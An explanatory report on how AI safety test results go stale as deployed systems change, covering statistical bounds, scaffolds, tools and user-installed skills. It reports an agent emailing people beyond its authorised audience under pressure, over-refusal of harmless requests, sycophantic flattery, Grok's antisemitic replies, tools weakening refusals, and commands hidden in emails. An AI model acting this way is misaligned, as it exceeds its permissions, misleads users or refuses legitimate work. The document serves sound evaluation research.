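# Assessing the safety of AI systems that change after release

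## What does it mean for a safety test to go stale?

An AI safety test measures how an AI system behaves when a request could lead to harm. Testers might ask a chatbot how to make a weapon, write to it as a person in a suicidal crisis, or give it a task that it could finish sooner by breaking a rule. They usually measure the harmful-response rate, which is the share of test requests that get a response they judge harmful. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. An increase from 10% to 15% is a rise of 5 percentage points.

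A safety test goes stale when its result no longer describes the product people are using, or how they use it. Developers run most safety tests before release on one fixed version of the product, a practice researchers call pre-deployment evaluation. The results often go stale because, after release, users add instructions and tools, businesses train the product further on company data, and developers update it.

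### Train, freeze, test, release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is usually developed and released. The developer trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal nodes act on one another. The developer then freezes the weights, so the network does not learn from the people who talk to it. Testers examine this frozen version, or snapshot, and the developer releases it. To improve the model, the developer trains a new version and repeats these steps.

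The value of test results after release depends on the model staying frozen. In the essay's example, a government safety institute tests a model M and writes a report on it before M is released to the public. The report describes the released product because M has not changed since the tests. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) calls testing before deployment the dominant approach in machine learning and argues that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment.

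Release checks vary by company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that includes automated question sets on maths, coding and personality. Staff experts also talk to the candidate version. Safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users trying to cause direct harm, can block a launch. Finally, a small number of real users try the candidate. A version that passes has been tested only as it was at the time, with the settings the testers chose.

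Even a product that never changes can behave worse than its test results suggested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. This gap exists at release, and it widens as the tests go stale because the product or its surroundings have changed since testing.

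### The model and the system

Much of the confusion about old test results comes from using one word for both the model and the system. The model is the trained network, defined by its weights. The system is what a person uses, which includes the model, its instructions, memory, tools, filters and the software around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems often include a scaffold, which is software around a model that splits up its task, calls it repeatedly and passes results on. A system's configuration is the full set of choices that define it at one moment, including its computing budget.

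Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, describes a model's behaviour as Pθ(d | c), the probability that a model with weights θ produces the output d when it receives the context c. The context is everything the surrounding software gives the model at that moment, including instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories and the results of earlier tool calls. Freezing the weights fixes θ, but c can still change, and it can differ from one customer to the next. Qiu therefore analyses the model and its surrounding infrastructure together. Qiu is concerned with how useful systems are, but the formula applies equally to harmful outputs.

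Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, showed how much a chatbot's behavior can depend on its instructions. According to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on July 7, 2025 switched on a set of outdated instructions. These included reflecting the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, replying like a human, and keeping things engaging. Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before every conversation, and not the underlying language model. If the company's account is right, a safety test of the model from the week before would still have been accurate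 about the model, but a poor guide to what people on X were reading.

### Who changes what

Users make the most visible changes. They write standing instructions, connect tools such as a calendar or mailbox, and switch memory on or off. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a reason for companies to offer these settings: with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

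A business customer may go further and build its own product on another company's model, with its own system prompt and scaffold, and offer it to the public under its own name. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the customer ends up with a different model from the one the developer tested.

The provider, the company that runs the model, can change nearly everything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by layer. At the model layer, the provider alters the weights, for instance by training the model further or by storing the weights at lower precision to save money. At the system layer, it edits system prompts, safety filters, document retrieval, tools and computing budgets, or changes the routing, which determines which model handles each request. At the surface, the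 chatbot and the programming interface may also behave differently under the same name. *Silent Updates* observes that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, although many changes happen at the system layer. A stable name is also little evidence that the model is unchanged. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions.

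OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 involved both layers. The company trained an updated model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and finished releasing it on April 25. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. That Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model. The test results were not stale, because OpenAI had tested the new version, with good results. But none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy, and retesting after a change only helps if the tests cover what the change affects.

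A system can also change through use, without anyone choosing a setting, which is called implicit adaptation. The most common form today comes from long-term memory, which is stored information about a user that the software gives the model in later conversations. The user may have switched memory on once and forgotten about it, but its contents grow with every chat. Memory doesn't change the model's weights, so a harmful entry can simply be deleted. Continual learning updates the weights from experience during use, so harmful changes can't be removed as simply. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models.

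In *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels* (2024), an abstract for a Stanford symposium on assessing adaptive AI, Judd and McGregor described the general problem for digital systems "configured directly or implicitly by users". They noted that a subtle change of prompt can adapt a system to a new setting or dramatically alter its outputs, and that the same output may be safe for one person and unsafe for another. Diet advice, for example, may be unsafe for somebody with an eating disorder. They proposed a safety label that varies with the user.

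### A shop's assistant

A hypothetical online shop that sells garden furniture pays an AI company for access to a model, writes instructions for handling orders and returns, and lets it look up orders by number. Before launch, the staff send the resulting assistant several hundred test requests, some abusive or manipulative, and the rate of harmful responses is low enough to go ahead. Over the following year, the shop makes four changes.

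| Change | What the tests covered | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| The manager adds an instruction to keep every customer happy | Refusals and refund answers under the old instructions | Whether the assistant now promises refunds against shop policy, or goes along with an angry customer's plan to harass the courier |
| The assistant gets access to the shop's email | Text that a customer reads on a screen | Messages to the wrong person; commands that a stranger hides in an incoming email |
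| The shop turns on long-term memory | Single conversations, each starting from nothing | Replies after months of stored remarks about a customer's health or money |
| The shop fine-tunes the model on its past chats | The original weights | The behaviour of the new weights, including refusals that worked before |

The AI company's own tests were at least run on the same model that the shop uses after the new instructions, the email access and the memory are added, but this is no longer true after fine-tuning. Four changes that can each be on or off also make sixteen configurations, and the shop tested only one. Testing each change alone would not be enough. In OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update, several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic.

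Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, ran a simulation close to the first half of this story. An AI agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager had a database of 415 made-up contacts, a simulated email tool and the job of sending quarterly updates. Only 14 contacts were eligible: they had to be existing clients, count as professional investors and have consented to marketing. During each run a manager sent six messages pressing for a bigger number of recipients, without ever permitting the agent to break a rule. When the agent's instructions spelled out the three conditions, it emailed people outside them in 4 of 15 runs. When the instructions said only that it "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting", it did so in 13 of 15, and in the worst run it contacted 220 people. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the specific instructions, a figure from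 a milder version with three messages.)

The model, data, tools and pressure were the same in both arms, so the instructions account for the difference, which is too large to attribute to chance. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere, because the comparison used one model, DeepSeek's, in one fictional firm. Another of Voroshilov's results is more directly relevant to testing. In ten runs with no pressure from the manager, the agent never widened its audience beyond the authorised one, so a firm that tested it only under those conditions would have passed it.

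### Three ways for a result to go stale

The shop's changes all altered the system, but a test result can also go stale when the system stays the same and its users or their requests change. If the shop starts selling pesticides, customers will begin to ask what to do when a child has swallowed some, and a test about refunds can't show whether the system answers them safely. Something similar happened to ChatGPT on a vast scale. In its review of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier.

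The test itself can also become outdated. Many safety tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) review how benchmarks lose their value. What counts as a particular harm changes, as when hate speech takes on new words and targets. Published questions leak into the training data of later models, and scores can become too close together to distinguish one system from another. Software libraries carry version numbers and retirement notices, but benchmarks have no comparable way of showing that they are out of date, and researchers keep citing them.

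Differences between human scorers can also hide changes in an AI system. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts live job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that reviewers scored between March and August 2026. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the raw scores levelled off even though the agent was improving. The agent's reliability also changed between its three logged updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about the agent's current state is as large as the biggest effect they saw from any update. They call this estimate imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps, and their scores concern matters such as frozen video and interruptions more than safety. Still, few others have estimated how long an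 evaluation stays valid. When Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern, 105 dealt with behaviour and 14 with whether the evidence holds over time.

This report is mainly about changes to the system. They are also the easiest cause of stale tests for a company to foresee, since somebody usually decides to make them.

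### A stale result may still be right

A change to an AI system removes a reason for relying on an old test result, but it does not show that the result is now false. The result is still evidence about the version that was tested. *Position* (2026) proposes that every evaluation score carry a period of validity, and that an expired score count as "uncertain, not disproved". *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns against discounting results by age alone. A newer model may score almost the same as its predecessor on a task that is easy for both, yet cross an important threshold in coding or medicine.

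How much retesting a change needs therefore depends on what it affects. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests after minor changes, and a renewed evaluation of the whole system after changes to the robot's core behaviour or to what it can physically do. By the same reasoning, the garden shop could check a handful of replies after rewording the assistant's greeting, but if it gave the assistant access to email, it would need new tests of how the assistant uses that access.

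Some changes lower the risk. A provider may add a filter that blocks harmful replies, or fix a fault that a test exposed. The interviewing agent improved over the months that Zhang and Esposito followed it. With a correction for the reviewers, its reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations, and serious failures fell from a peak of 6.3% of interviews to 2.5%. Anyone still relying on the March scores in August would have thought the agent worse than it was.

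## How much does an old test result prove about a changed system?

Suppose the garden shop had sent its assistant 3,000 test requests before launch and found no harmful replies. The true rate of harmful replies could still be above zero, because 3,000 requests can miss a rare failure. We can calculate a statistical upper bound on that rate from the test result, but whether the bound still holds after the system changes depends on what changed and by how much.

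### The rule of three

If a system fails on a share p of requests, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. So if a system passes all n tests, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 tests the bound is 0.1%, or one harmful reply per 1,000 requests. One failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

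*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to published safety benchmarks. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of producing that result. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests with no failures.

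Nuclear engineers use the same kind of calculation. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, they ran the reactor's shutdown software through 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000 incidents. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that an industrial safety standard sets for such claims. These include testing with the same mix of demands as real operation, keeping the runs independent, and being able to detect any failure.

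AI safety tests often break these conditions. Benchmark authors write many requests from the same template, so a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well. In one of Kaur's examples, requests come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which divides the effective number of tests by 3.4. The shop's 3,000 tests would then count as roughly 880, with a bound near 0.34%. A hundred messages count as only one test if an expert adjusts each in light of the last reply. The bound also depends on scoring, and it doubles if the scorer misses half of all harmful replies.

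Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe reply once and a harmful one the next time. The rule of three allows for this if the tests use the same randomness setting as the live product. Many tests instead use only the reply the model gives when it picks the most likely word at each step. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model always picked the most likely word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When they let it choose words partly at random and collected 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

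### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose the system stays the same but people start asking it for different things. Let f(x) be the chance that request x gets a harmful reply, and let a(x) and b(x) be that request's share of use before and after the shift. If no request becomes more than w times as common, then b(x) ≤ w·a(x) for every x, and

new failure rate = Σ b(x)·f(x) ≤ w · Σ a(x)·f(x) = w × old failure rate.

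With w = 5, the shop's bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. This covers the worst case, in which the requests that became five times as common are the ones that fail.

The calculation assumes that f(x) has not changed and that somebody can defend a value for w. If the shop starts selling pesticides, questions about poisoned children rise from a negligible share of use to a noticeable one, so w is enormous and the old bound is useless. New users who ask about the same topics in different words also change the mix, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change its chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

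Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of requests puts no limit on the failure rate for another unless some assumption links the two. A value for w is one such assumption, but it is hard to justify for public benchmarks. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks.

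Testers who know how many tests they ran on each class of request can do better than a single w. If class i had nᵢ clean tests and its unknown failure rate is qᵢ, the clean results imply that Σ nᵢqᵢ is at most about 3. In the worst case, all the failures are in the class with the most use per test, so the overall bound is 3 times the largest value of (share of use ÷ number of tests). Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with 3,000 clean tests in five classes, one of which has only 6 tests because it makes up 0.2% of use. When that class grows to 10.2% of use, the bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1% by the formula, or to 4.0% by an exact calculation. Another 300 clean tests on that class would have kept the bound near 0.2%.

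If the old tests found some failures, testers can also update the estimated failure rate itself. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting the results by how often each class of input occurs in use. Say an assistant failed on 2% of order questions and 10% of refund questions, in a test with equal numbers of each. The average is 6%, but if order questions make up 90% of use, the reweighted estimate is 2.8%. If the tests found no failures, reweighting doesn't change the estimate, because it is zero for every class.

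### When some use moves to an untested configuration

Now suppose that 20% of the shop's conversations move to a configuration that nobody has tested, such as one with email access. The overall failure rate is 0.8 times the rate in the old configuration plus 0.2 times the rate in the new one. The old tests put an upper bound of 0.1% on the first rate but none on the second, which could in principle be 100%. The overall bound is therefore 0.08% + 20%, or about 20%. This assumes that the conversations that stay in the old configuration have the same mix of requests as before. If they instead included all the risky requests, the 0.08% would rise only to 0.1%.

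Nobody would expect every email conversation to end in harm. A lower estimate may well be right, but it has to be based on knowledge of how similar the two configurations are. Configurations that seem similar can still behave differently. In Voroshilov's simulation, vaguer instructions alone made the agent break the rules far more often.

If the shop treats each configuration as a class of its own, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula applies, and 300 clean tests of the new configuration with email access lower the overall bound from 20% to 0.2%. But customers can create far more configurations than anyone can test 300 times.

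### When the system itself changes

An update can change the replies to any request, so neither calculation above covers it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a drift statistic, D, for comparing two consecutive versions of a system. Testers send the same requests to both versions and classify each result by outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. D is the probability that the two versions produce different outcomes for the same request.

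For a safety bound, the outcomes should be "safe" and "unsafe". A request can be unsafe under the new version only if it was unsafe under the old one or its outcome changed, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + D.

If the drift D is 2%, the shop's bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. The actual failure rate must also have risen. At most 0.1% of requests were unsafe before, so at most 0.1% can have changed from unsafe to safe. That means at least 1.9% changed from safe to unsafe.

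When the old version failed more often, a large D can include many improvements. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies only negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong. Updates usually raise the average score but still cause such flips. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 tasks, and each update broke 17 to 40 of them.

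The drift bound assumes that the mix of requests stays the same and that D is known. Testers can only estimate D from a sample, and detecting a small drift takes a large sample. Abbas and colleagues also point out that D misses a change in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same, so a polite refund answer and a dangerous one would both count as "answering". Sorting replies into safe and unsafe avoids this problem, but then somebody has to judge the new version's replies, and those judgements already give an estimate of the new failure rate. D saves work mainly when a computer can show that most replies are the same in both versions, which leaves only the others to judge.

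Random outputs make the drift bound less informative. Suppose every request has a 10% chance of a harmful reply and the system has not changed at all. Two runs will still differ on whether the reply is harmful for 18% of requests (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Adding that 18% to the original 10% failure rate gives an upper bound of 28%, which is correct but well above the actual rate of 10%.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often four small open models responded differently to the same harmful request, using 876 requests. Larsen ran each request five times, changing only the random seed, and an AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. At the least random setting, between 5% and 12% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model. At the most random setting tested, about 13% to 24% did. Some of this variation came from the judge.

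An obvious remedy is to measure how often repeated answers from the same version differ, and subtract that from the difference between versions. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) did this for a system that looks up documents before answering factual questions. The model and its instructions stayed fixed while the document collection grew. Across 400 questions, answers from before and after the change differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, while repeated answers from the same version differed 10.9% of the time, an excess of 10.25 points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because improved answers largely offset the worsened ones.

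The excess is good evidence that a change had an effect, but it can't replace D in the safety bound. Suppose an update raises the chance of a harmful reply from 0% to 10% on every request. The two versions then disagree 10% of the time. The old version never disagrees with itself, and the new one disagrees with itself 18% of the time, which averages to 9%. Subtracting this average from 10% leaves an excess of 1 percentage point, although the failure rate has risen by 10 percentage points.

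### Averages can hide a group at risk

Each of these bounds applies to the average over all requests. If 1% of users get harmful replies 10% of the time and nobody else does, the overall rate is 0.1%, which is within the shop's bound. In general, a bound of 0.1% allows a rate of up to 0.1% ÷ s in a group that accounts for a share s of use, so a group that accounts for 0.1% of use could get harmful replies every time.

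Counting tests gives the same answer. About 30 of the 3,000 test requests would come from a group that accounts for 1% of use, and 30 clean tests give a bound of 10%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 clean tests on the group's own requests.

Abbas and colleagues therefore argue that limits on failure rates should hold for each affected group as well as overall. They note that language models are known to work worse for some languages and social groups. Testers can run separate tests in Spanish or Hindi fairly easily. Testing is harder when the request doesn't reveal the group, as when someone with an eating disorder asks for diet advice without mentioning the disorder. A scorer who sees only the text may mark the reply as safe.

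### Does evidence decay?

Some researchers treat the ageing of test results as a gradual process. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, start from the idea that a decision, such as keeping a system in use, needs a minimum level of confidence, τ, which is higher when a mistake would do more harm. Confidence begins at C₀ when the evidence is new and then shrinks:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−λt)

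Here λ is the decay rate. Confidence falls from its starting level, C₀, to the required minimum, τ, after ln(C₀/τ)/λ, and the system then needs new evidence. If confidence starts at 95%, the minimum is 80% and λ is 5% a month, the evidence lasts about three and a half months. If λ is 1% a month, it lasts about seventeen months.

The result depends almost entirely on the decay rate, λ, and Srivastava and Sah have no measured value for it. They call the curve illustrative and write that real decay often comes in jumps and that confidence can also rise. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI agents that make economic decisions, uses the same formula and does not specify the rate either. It describes the decay as slow at first and faster later, but an exponential curve falls fastest at the start.

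The three carry-over calculations depend on how far the mix of requests has shifted, how much use has moved to an untested configuration, and how many outcomes an update has changed, but not on how much time has passed. Without such changes, a test result can hold for years, but a single update can make it worthless within hours. A result's age is useful mainly as a stand-in for unrecorded changes. Zhang and Esposito's estimate for their interviewing agent is consistent with this, since it rested on a few sudden jumps.

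To produce a meaningful decay curve, researchers would first need to define confidence in a way they could check, for example as the share of old safety claims that a new test confirms. They would then need to repeat the same tests, with the same scoring, on many systems at different ages, and record what had changed in each. The results would show how many claims still held after one month or six, and whether age predicted anything after accounting for the known changes. The curve would probably differ between kinds of harm and kinds of system.

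Researchers have done similar work on models that make predictions. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tracks how four standard types of model lost quality with time since training, using data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. For models that predict suicide attempts, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares a model trained some years earlier with a current one on the same year's data, and averages the loss in quality over the available years. Safety claims are harder to track this way because harmful replies are rare, so each measurement would need thousands of tests.

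Other proposals tie an assessment's expiry to events. Mirto and colleagues want assessments to state which changes would invalidate them and how much retesting would follow. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. The reviewers recommend asking how long such an argument stays valid, and why. They also want the argument to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, since the company is actively developing some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on.

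*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets rules for deciding whether old evidence still applies after a system changes. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a retest, and a small patch requires a person to check that the evidence still holds. In an invented example of an agent that handles refunds, a major model update invalidates the tests of oversized refunds. The results of a drill on how quickly failures are detected remain valid, because the drill doesn't depend on the model.

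Srivastava has not tested whether these rules work in practice or modeled how the effects of many small patches accumulate. A company using the rules would need to limit the total D, because the D values of successive updates can add up. Twenty patches with a D of 0.1% each could together raise the failure rate by 2 percentage points, even if none looked important on its own.

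## What changes when users alter the instructions, scaffold, tools or computing budget?

The garden shop can change its assistant a good deal without changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the instructions, build a new scaffold, connect more tools, or pay for more computing on each task. After any of these changes, the model receives different text, and its output can have different effects.

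Instructions describe a situation to the model, such as who is asking and what counts as a good result. A scaffold determines which text the model reads at each step, and may split a question so that no single call contains all of it. Tools let the model act on what it writes, so an assistant that wrongly agrees to a refund can also pay it if it has access to the shop's payment system. A larger computing budget lets the system work for longer or try again after a failure.

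### Six models in three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds change the results of ordinary safety benchmarks. The experiment tested six leading models, in their February 2026 versions, on four benchmarks. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined into one benchmark, test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound harmful. The sycophancy benchmark describes a user with strong opinions and tests whether the model simply agrees.

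Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model can reason and call a calculator, a text search or a notepad before it answers. In the multi-agent scaffold, the model criticises its answer in a second call and may then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls, and combines the results. Gringras pre-registered the study by filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and listed later departures from the plan, such as adding the sixth model.

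The analysis covers 60,112 scored answers. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when used directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both scaffolds were within 2 percentage points of direct use, the margin Gringras had set in advance for calling two set-ups equivalent. With map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

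These averages combine large changes in both directions. On BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% for passages that leave the answer open, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% for passages that state the answer.

The wording of a scaffold's instructions can by itself make a model's answers less accurate, even when the instructions are meant to improve safety. Gringras ran a chain of four model calls with milder or stronger instructions to look for bias. The mildest wording changed accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ by less than 4 points in each of the six models. The strongest lowered it in all six, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). With the strongest wording, the models also replied "unknown" to 31.6% of questions whose answer was stated in the passage, up from 9.4%.

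### The lost answer options

Most of the decline in safety under map-reduce occurred on TruthfulQA, where the share of safe answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy benchmark all use multiple-choice questions, and the model usually drops the answer options when it splits a question. Gringras recorded the text at each stage for 150 questions and found option markers in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 sub-questions. The separate calls therefore usually answered without the options, and the last call had to turn their answers into a choice.

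Gringras tested this explanation by putting the options back into every sub-question, using 200 questions and five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The restored prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery.

If losing the options had only turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, scores should have gone up. In a separate experiment with matched questions, scores were higher on the open-ended version than on the multiple-choice version by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they were 9.2 points lower. Scoring may explain part of these gaps, because a program reads the chosen letter in multiple-choice questions, while an AI judge assesses the answers to open-ended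 ones. A company could still report a much better sycophancy score by making the questions open-ended, with the same model and no scaffold.

Sycophancy also showed the largest difference between models. Under map-reduce, the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while for Llama 4 it rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions. The average over five models moved by only 0.4 points, so a customer of either company could not have used it to predict how their model would change.

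One possible reason is that some sub-questions repeat the user's politics, values or opinions. This happened in about half of Opus 4.6's questions and a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases when this happened and in 46.0% when it didn't. But DeepSeek's model repeated such details even more often than Opus 4.6 and lost only 4.2 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

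### How much of this is a change in safety?

Much of the map-reduce loss would not occur in the garden shop, because customers don't send lettered answer choices with their questions. The loss also depends on how programmers build the scaffold. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek's model, Gringras's version lost 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular software toolkit, also gave each separate call the original question, and lost 4 points.

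Some of the difference does look like a change in behaviour. XSTest and OR-Bench have no answer options that map-reduce could drop, yet it still changed their results. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, and Llama 4 refused 83.2% of unsafe requests, down from 94.4%. The overall score on this set rose by 8.4 points. Three quarters of its requests are harmless, so a scaffold that makes models more compliant can raise the score even while they answer more unsafe requests.

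Splitting a request between model calls can also separate a question from the detail that makes it urgent. If a customer writes that a child has swallowed weedkiller and asks how to get the stain out of the child's shirt, a call that receives only the question about the stain contains nothing to suggest that the child needs a doctor. Multiple-choice benchmarks don't measure this kind of failure.

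The study is also limited to bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and does not test whether an agent does something dangerous with real tools. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points without that model. Nobody could have predicted a scaffold's effect on one model from its effect on another, and this is the result that generalizes best.

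### Scaffolds can reorder a ranking

A public leaderboard's scaffold may also favour some models, which can mislead a shop that chooses its model from the leaderboard. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, on nine benchmarks of what agents can do. It measured how closely the rankings of the same models matched between two scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

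More test questions do little to solve this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

M ÷ (M + I/n),

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, I is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, a ranking based on one scaffold has a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks it includes. Four scaffolds raise it to 0.8. In Hardy and colleagues' data, even infinitely many tasks would have added at most about 0.10.

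Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were much more reliable, at 0.935 or above. A customer can therefore rely on a leaderboard position when using the exact combination ranked, but not when building a new scaffold for the model. The estimates for single benchmarks are rough because most benchmarks included only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the lowest estimate runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The estimates also concern ability rather than safety.

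### Tools weaken refusals

Many safety tests check whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request in conversation. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) moved the same harmful requests step by step from chat to tool use, testing eight models whose weights anyone can download. Adding a system prompt written for an agent barely changed refusal rates. The researchers then listed tools that could carry out the request, while still telling the model to reply in words. Refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 8.5 to 54.5 percentage points.

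When Rodríguez and colleagues told the models to act, refusal rates fell further, to between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points below their level in chat. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in chat and 9.6% when told to act. An AI judge scored the chat replies, while a program searched the later ones for the harmful tool calls, so some of the drop may again come from the difference in scoring. But the researchers also examined the models' internal activity. They found that information about the harm was still present after the tools were added, though the models needed a stronger signal to refuse.

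Even tools that can do no damage themselves have this effect. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models tools for zooming into a picture, labelling its contents, reading text in it and running code. They asked the models harmful questions about pictures, such as how to pick the pocket of the person shown. The tools raised the rate at which every model failed to refuse, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5%.

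A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to almost the same failure rate as a working one, so calling a tool seems to matter more than what it returns. Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool results bury the original request under other text. Repeating the request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6%, which supports this explanation. They also found more failures after more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model may make more calls on requests it is going to answer anyway.

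*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared refusals in chat with tool calls on 2,304 prompts, and concluded that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to its safety with tools. In some cases, models behaved differently with tools on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. If the garden shop connects its assistant to email, the refusals the shop recorded before launch are weak evidence about what the assistant will send.

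### Skills that users install

Users can also add skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with code, for an agent to follow when doing a particular job. Most come from public marketplaces, though some agents write their own. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites counts of 15,082 skills in one marketplace in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later, far more than any developer can test.

Some skills are unsafe in themselves. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 skills in December 2025 and, according to *SkillProbe* (2026), found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The survey could not include skills that had already disappeared from the marketplaces, and malicious skills probably disappear more often.

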